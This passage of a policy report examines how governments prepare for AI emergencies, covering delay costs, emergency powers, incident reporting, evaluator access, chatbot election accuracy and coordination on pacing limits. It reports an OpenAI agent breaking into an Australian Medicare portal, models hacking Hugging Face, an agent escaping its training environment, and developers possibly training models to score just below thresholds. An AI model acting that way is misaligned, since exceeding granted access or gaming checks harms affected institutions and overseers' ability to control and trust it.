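That figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the rise over 18 months could be anywhere from 12-fold to 1,500-fold. The models' final scores in the same experiments, regardless of how much computing time they used, doubled only every 14.6 months. At that rate, they would rise 2.4-fold in 18 months.

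Neither number measures AI progress as a whole. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose problems worth solving, and its tasks run on a single chip with quick, clear scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models, the models' efficiency fell by about half or more, although the drop wasn't statistically significant because there were only four tasks. Abilities also improve at different rates. In the 180 days between a January 2025 executive order and the AI plan it commissioned, the length of software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled, while the best score on a test of basic reasoning rose from 41.7% to 62.4%, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*.

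The danger a model poses to a hospital also depends on the hospital's defences, so a model that designs experiments 64 times as efficiently isn't 64 times as dangerous. Extending a three-month doubling time over the AI Act's six years and seven months would also give an absurd result, a rise of more than 80 million-fold. An official estimating the harm from a delay should use a doubling time for the specific danger, and only over the period for which the trend is likely to hold.

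### How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting also has a benefit, because a government that learns more is less likely to ban something harmless or adopt a rule that doesn't work. A simple model can weigh the two. Suppose a government waits *T* months before it decides, and its total cost is

*D*(e^(*gT*) − 1) + *K*e^(−*sT*).

The first term is the harm from waiting, which *D* scales and which grows at a monthly rate *g*. The second is the expected cost of a mistake. It equals *K* if the government decides at once, and falls at a rate *s* as evidence comes in. At the best moment to decide, a little more waiting would add exactly as much harm as it saves in mistakes, so *gD*e^(*gT*) = *sK*e^(−*sT*). Solving for *T* gives the best wait:

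*T*\* = ln(*sK*/(*gD*)) / (*g* + *s*).

If this is negative, the government should decide at once. The table uses invented numbers, with *D* = 1 throughout.

| Situation | *g* | *s* | *K* | Best wait (months) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Fast-growing harm | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Fast-growing harm, reversible decision | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
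| Fast-growing harm, faster learning | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

If a government still waits 12.3 months when harm speeds up, as in the second situation, its loss is 40.7, nearly four times the lowest it could achieve. Making the decision reversible shortens the wait and reduces the loss, because a mistake does less damage. Faster learning, which might come from better technical staff, barely shortens the wait but makes the eventual decision much better. A government that learns very little while it waits should decide sooner.

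Slow implementation is another reason to decide early. If an order takes *L* months to have an effect, harm keeps growing in the meantime, and the best wait shrinks by *gL*/(*g* + *s*). In the second situation, a three-month implementation delay cuts the best wait from 5.2 months to 3.4. If implementation takes longer than about nine months, the government should decide immediately.

Nobody can measure *D* or *K* well before an emergency, so ministers can't use the model to choose which week to act. The model also assumes that governments learn only by waiting, when they can learn a lot from a temporary rule. But it helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who wants strict AI rules now probably expects harm to grow quickly, while someone who wants to wait may expect bad rules to be damaging and hard to repeal.

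### Plans, triggers and delegated powers

Officials can do much of their deliberating before an emergency. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan and colleagues call the ability to change policy quickly "policy agility". A typical American regulation takes two to three years from proposal to implementation, but Congress negotiated and passed the CARES Act, its pandemic relief law of March 2020, in just over a week.

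They recommend that a standing group, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council, write a playbook for each kind of AI risk. Each playbook would list the legal powers available and the people to notify. If a new model could automate serious cyberattacks, for example, officials would already know who could demand a pause and what evidence an order had to cite. Such plans need regular updates, but the American government went eight years without substantively revising its 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan.

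Britain is making similar preparations. In July 2026, its Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for testing policies, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and announces work on how to respond. But plans achieve little unless someone has the authority to carry them out, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

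A preset trigger commits a government to act when something measurable happens, which saves time arguing about whether the situation is serious enough. Many current proposals are vague about what the trigger would be. In July 2026, after OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Summaries of the SAFE AI Act refer to "serious and immediate danger", and a California proposal refers to an "emergency". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, points out that neither phrase specifies what evidence would be enough.

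Precise triggers have problems too. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 67 models, of which only 18 are dangerous. A government that banned every flagged model would be wrong nearly three times out of four. An automatic trigger should therefore set off a brief, minor measure, such as a two-week hold on release while experts look more closely. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold, so testers should keep some tests secret.

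Legislators can save more time by delegating a narrow power in advance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian federal agencies to fix a security problem within hours or days. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a remote-access tool with a critical flaw. Egan and colleagues explain that the law requires the agency to use "the least intrusive means possible" for the "shortest period practicable", and doesn't let it give such orders to the military or to most private companies. An equivalent power over AI developers would affect private property and millions of users, so it would need stronger safeguards.

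### When emergency powers don't end

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency that justified them. In November 1979, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. Under American law, such an emergency expires each year unless the president, who holds the powers, extends it. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto its resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

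Declaring a national emergency can activate more than 130 legal powers, but only the president can do it, as Gioino noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) after Sanders tried. Egan and colleagues count 71 declarations since 1976, of which 65 relied mainly on a law about international transactions. Many of these emergencies are long-running sanctions policies, so how long they last doesn't by itself show that presidents have abused power at home.

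Requiring legislators to vote on extensions doesn't always keep emergency powers temporary. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. Just before the state of emergency ended two years later, parliament wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 lapsed on schedule after two years. These cases show that an expiry date can work, but they are too few to show how often it does.

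Expiry dates can also remove a power that a government still needs. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies for national defence, and is one of the strongest tools for learning about dangerous AI models. Its main provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later. A better design might make the power to gather information permanent but have orders that restrict people or companies expire within weeks unless legislators vote to extend them. Before an emergency, outsiders can check who has to approve an extension, and after the danger has passed they can count the orders still in force.

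A review after each emergency can show whether officials acted too late or used more power than they needed. One model was the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts that investigated serious incidents, including a 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud services, and published its findings. But the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A review body is more likely to survive if a law guarantees its existence and its access to records. Britain is considering how to collect reports of AI near misses, which would let officials learn from failures that did no harm.

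### Do courts and legislatures help by slowing decisions?

Slow procedures give people time to find mistakes. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added such rules before adopting the act. A law completed in one year would have lacked them. But legislators also set a deadline for high-risk systems that the EU then had to postpone, so three years of debate didn't prevent a basic error about implementation.

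Legislation also tends to last longer than a leader's order. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Critics objected that he was stretching a defence law into peacetime regulation, and Trump ended the requirement 15 months later. A new law would have taken longer to pass but been harder to undo. Companies have more reason to hire staff and change their systems for a rule they expect to survive the next election.

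Courts protect against leaders who exceed their powers, and they can act fairly quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. That is fast for a constitutional case, but a dangerous AI model could spread around the world in that time.

The case for deciding slowly is strongest where a wrong decision would be hard to undo, such as a permanent ban on a technology or a new power to monitor citizens. It is much weaker for a short suspension of a model that runs on its developer's own computers. In banking crises, needing consent from too many people could stall a rescue, while needing it from too few made a government's promises less believable. A law could let one minister suspend a model immediately, give a judge a few days to review the order,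 and end the suspension after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. Emergency exercises should include the judge and legislators as well as the minister, because an order that a court overturns after a week may do little to contain the danger.

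## Does accurate information about AI reach officials and the public?

A minister can't suspend a dangerous AI model without knowing about the danger, which the company that built the model usually discovers first. The public needs accurate information too, and increasingly gets its information from AI systems. A country can inform one group well and the other badly, so each needs separate indicators.

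| Who needs the information | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Days from an incident until an official with authority learns of it | A developer that never looks for incidents has none to report |
| Officials | Share of serious incidents that reach a regulator | Nobody knows the full number of incidents |
| Officials | What outside evaluators may examine and publish | Wide access helps less if the company removes the evidence from the report |
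| The public | Share of chatbot answers that are accurate | An average ignores how many people use each chatbot |
| The public | How well people tell true claims from false ones | Most tests use far more false claims than people meet in daily life |

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a health statistics agency and failed, then broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI usually applies to its public products. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

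Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
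| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 |

About 90% of the 92 days passed before OpenAI sent its email. The company found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It then waited so it could finish investigating and give a detailed account, but has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it was working to do better.

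The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox, which staff checked once a day, and Services Australia didn't ask for more details until 22 September. A dedicated contact for AI developers would have saved a few days, but faster detection at OpenAI could have saved weeks.

OpenAI took 29 days to report the breach, but Services Australia often took longer to report its own. An audit found that the agency reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The comparison is rough because those breaches involved personal information and needed a different kind of assessment. But it shows why an indicator of notification time should cover public agencies as well as AI companies.

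### What must developers report?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. Developers have two days if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. Companies that provide high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under the act, but the EU has postponed most of the part of the law that contains it.

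California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as injury or death resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

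The Medicare breach probably falls outside California's definition, because it injured nobody and apparently involved no deception of OpenAI. The European code's five-day deadline is more likely to apply, though lawyers could dispute whether it covers an internal model that acted outside Europe. Even if both laws applied, they would have required OpenAI to tell officials in Brussels and Sacramento, but not in Australia.

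A method that biologists use to count fish can help estimate what share of incidents these duties catch. Suppose a regulator receives reports of 40 incidents in a year, journalists and researchers independently find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The regulator has caught 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If it also caught about 40% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. Dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total is probably higher and the regulator's share lower.

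### What may outside evaluators see and publish?

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong, so governments and the public rely partly on outside evaluators to learn about dangers earlier. AI companies give these evaluators access voluntarily, and the two sides have argued over what the evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what is published because they were concerned about trade secrets.

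Two days after that story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

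OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI has admitted more organisations than Anthropic, which has given one team unusually broad access.

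METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how much the right to redact matters. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers must take much of the conclusion on trust.

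METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Otherwise, readers could not have known how much was missing.

Access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain and called a speed-up of more than two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). An official who had read only the public version would have had less reason to prepare.

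### Why confidential reports can reveal more

People often hide mistakes that could embarrass them or get them fired. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for errors they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. Denmark then made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free from punishment. The number of reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety. Because Denmark made all three changes at once, the figures can't show how much of the increase came from confidentiality. But flying surely didn't become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so most of the extra reports must have described problems that would previously have stayed hidden.

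AI companies have similar reasons to stay quiet, and they also fear helping competitors and hackers. So California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. A similar arrangement could let a government institute read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

Secrecy makes it harder to hold a regulator to account for ignoring alarming reports. Other organisations also need to know about flaws that affect them. Bank regulators could name weak banks in 2009 partly because the government was ready to support those banks with public money, and AI regulators have no equivalent remedy for a company whose model fails. A sensible compromise would be to keep reports of near misses confidential, publish the patterns in them quickly, and require companies to tell anyone whose systems a model has entered. OpenAI would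 then have had to notify Australia directly by a legal deadline.

### How accurate are chatbots about voting?

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. The November 2026 midterm elections therefore offered a good test of what these systems tell the public. Voting rules are a hard subject because, like official advice in an emergency, they differ between states and change often.

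In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reports on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers asked common questions, worded exactly as they appeared in Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated fact. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

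Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When asked voting questions in Spanish, the chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had used a developer interface for part of the test, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

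Chatbots were also recommending candidates, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. NPR tested five chatbots with three invented voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three more prompts, four of them listed candidates for the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit such answers and didn't reflect normal use. Anthropic's own sample supports OpenAI's point about normal use. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, while 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, according to *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026).

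Earlier tests found higher error rates. In May, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. These studies used different questions and standards, so the lower October figure doesn't prove that chatbots improved. A useful indicator would involve asking the same questions every month, weighting each chatbot by its number of users, and counting potentially harmful errors separately.

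### Can AI change what people believe?

People can also instruct chatbots to mislead others. The largest experiment on this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The version optimised most heavily for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but around 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which also tended to make them less accurate.

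Opinions about candidates in a familiar contest are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

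In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model argued either for or against the theory, and was about as effective at raising belief in it as at lowering it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

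All three experiments measured people who had agreed to a conversation. A propagandist would first have to get people to start one, which is much harder than persuading a paid research participant.

### Is misinformation the main danger?

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that most people see little false information online and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who already want it. During the 2016 American election, for example, 1% of the Twitter users in one study accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sites. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, making it cheaper to produce will increase consumption only modestly, even though many politicians and commentators treat false information as one of the greatest threats from AI.

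Much of this evidence predates chatbots, which can bring false claims to people who weren't looking for them. A few people who believe a false claim can also do serious harm, for example by attacking a hospital or a power station. But the research weakens the case for using the number of false posts as an indicator, because true stories can mislead too.

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on how headlines affect people with data on how many Americans saw each story in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, mainly because far more people saw them. One popular example was a newspaper's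 accurate report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination.

People can also be misinformed because they reject true information. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, by Pfänder and Altay (2025), combined 67 papers with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but they were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested common remedies such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, and found that they also made people more doubtful of true information.

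Researchers often measure discernment, the share of true claims that people believe minus the share of false claims they believe. This measure can mislead. Suppose that 95 of every 100 claims a person sees are true, and that a media literacy campaign has the following effects.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| True claims believed | 70% | 68% |
| False claims believed | 40% | 20% |
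| Discernment | 30 points | **48 points** |
| Mistakes per 100 claims | **30.5** | 31.4 |

Discernment rises sharply, but the person makes slightly more mistakes, because even a small increase in doubt affects many more true claims than false ones. The campaign might still be worthwhile if the false claims were dangerous, such as a fake cure. But in a fast shock, dismissing a genuine warning could do as much damage as believing a fake one. Surveys should therefore report belief in true claims separately, and include official warnings among those claims.

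## How well can governments, companies and the public act together?

Even when everyone believes a warning about AI, agencies, companies and households may fail to act on it together. Trust makes cooperation cheaper because people who trust one another spend less on contracts and inspections. But coordination also needs rules about who must do what, someone who can bring the parties together, and a way to check that they comply.

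Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back until their safety methods improve. Both would rather hold back together than race together, but each would do best by racing while the other holds back. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first. In the last column, inspectors catch 80% of violations early enough for the other developer to start racing too, in which case each gets a payoff of 1.

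| A | B | Payoffs without checks | Average payoffs with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 4 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 0 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without checks, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both held back. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A still does better by racing, which gets it 4 instead of 3.

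With checks, cheating pays 1.6 on average, so neither company wants to break a joint pause. But a company that holds back alone gets only 0.8, so two suspicious companies may still race. This is where trust matters. If inspectors catch a share *p* of violations, A should hold back when it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above

(1 − *p*) / (2*p*).

Good inspections let two rivals, A and B, cooperate with very little trust. If inspectors catch 40% of violations, A must be more than 75% sure that B will cooperate, but only 12.5% sure if they catch 80%.

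Whether inspections can secure a joint pause depends on the payoffs. A company that expects to win the race, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, may prefer to keep racing, and inspections won't change that. Inspections also fail if a cheater can gain a decisive lead before anyone notices.

### Limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and could loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

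Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules. In September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the table's terms, the proposal describes the payoff from joint restraint but not the checks that would make it stable.

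The post suggests perplexity as a shared measure of progress, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in an article earlier that month. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next word as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and work as an assistant.

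Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of four OpenAI models, with figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score combines many benchmarks.

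| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make models harder to align with human intentions.

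Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to read training code and data to catch subtler ones. Companies might also keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit then lapsed, or someone stole the methods, AI could advance suddenly.

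Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect the limit to provide some extra time even if it doesn't last, and think companies could improve a flawed standard later. Each company currently measures loss on its own data, so the results aren't comparable, but an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test.

Faisal reports that Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: a capability score after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results. The combination would be harder to game, but a limit based on the research estimate would be difficult to enforce. When METR assessed AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that the company later redacted had several plausible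 interpretations. A company close to a limit could choose the interpretation most favourable to it.

A voluntary agreement also does not bind companies that refuse to join, and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Legislation could solve both problems. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for such a law, including evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

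### The Manchester Compact

Britain also wants governments to agree on AI safety, and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to conclude a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

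The plan gives the talks a convenor, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. The four aims are too broad to test, though the AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The plan would have experts check developers, but nobody would check whether governments keep their promises. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and Britain's presidency lasts only a year. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, lists American reservations, China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies as further obstacles.

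Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is understandable, since most leading developers are based elsewhere. But a domestic law would make Britain's request more credible, because it would be asking other countries to accept independent checks while its own institute still needs companies' permission to test their models.

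Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about international AI rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. They thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, and over 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. A forecast for 2035 doesn't rule out a modest agreement in 2027. By the end of that year, outsiders could judge the Compact by counting the G20 members that legally require independent checks on developers.

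### Measuring coordination before an emergency

One useful indicator is how long it takes to convene everyone whose help is needed. South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, health officials met more than 20 medical companies and asked them to develop tests, and regulators approved the first test on 4 February. A government could time the same steps in an unannounced AI drill. Since a quick meeting may settle nothing, observers should also record when the participants agree on who will do what.

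Joint exercises can reveal problems that an index misses. In 2019, American officials from 12 states and many federal agencies rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and how states should request supplies. That same month, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world. Similar problems hampered the response to COVID-19 a few months later. A single case can't show that exercises generally predict better than indexes, but it suggests that the share of problems found in one exercise that agencies fix before the next would be a good indicator.

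Information that companies share to their own disadvantage is better evidence of cooperation than a joint statement. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic published its own figures in response. It has also released data on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents and how it allocates computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For safety, a more important number would be how many days pass between one developer finding a dangerous flaw and the others learning of it.

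Researchers can also measure how well companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would get no credit. Recent pauses are also hard for outsiders to verify. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, but a rival would need an auditor to confirm the delay before relying on it.

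### Central direction or many independent attempts?

A central authority can make everyone follow the same plan, while independent organisations can try several responses and survive the failure of any one. Which is better depends on whether success requires everyone's compliance or only one good solution.

| Independent organisations | Chance that all comply, if each has a 95% chance | Chance that at least one finds a solution, if each has a 20% chance |
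|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 49% |
| 30 | 21% | 99.9% |

Central rules work better for holding back a dangerous kind of model, because everyone has to comply, while many separate teams work better for finding a defence against it, because only one has to succeed. The number of developers able to build the most advanced AI therefore matters a great deal. Experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey were divided on this, with 46% expecting only a few actors to have this ability in 2035 and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens.

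Central direction can also turn one mistake into a national failure. In February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention distributed COVID-19 tests with a faulty component. Other laboratories needed federal authorisation to use their own tests, and regulators did not relax that rule until 29 February. South Korea's officials also directed testing centrally, but they had several companies making tests, so one faulty product would have done less damage. Governments could similarly set one limit for dangerous AI models and fund several independent teams to work on defences.

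### How much do people trust their governments?

Surveys of interpersonal trust usually ask whether most people can be trusted. The OECD measures trust in national government by asking people to rate theirs from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), and counts answers of 6 or more as trust.

On average, 40% of people in 33 OECD countries trusted their government in late 2025, while 43% had little or no trust, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). The country figures below come mostly from the Central Statistics Office's *Trust Survey 2025* (2026), and the Greek figure comes from ot.gr (2026). The United States didn't take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service asked Americans an identical question in spring 2026 and reported the results in *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*.

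| Country | Trust in national government |
|---|---|
| Switzerland | 62% |
| Canada | 50% |
| Japan | 46% |
| Ireland | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 33% |
| United States | 27% |
| Greece | 24% |

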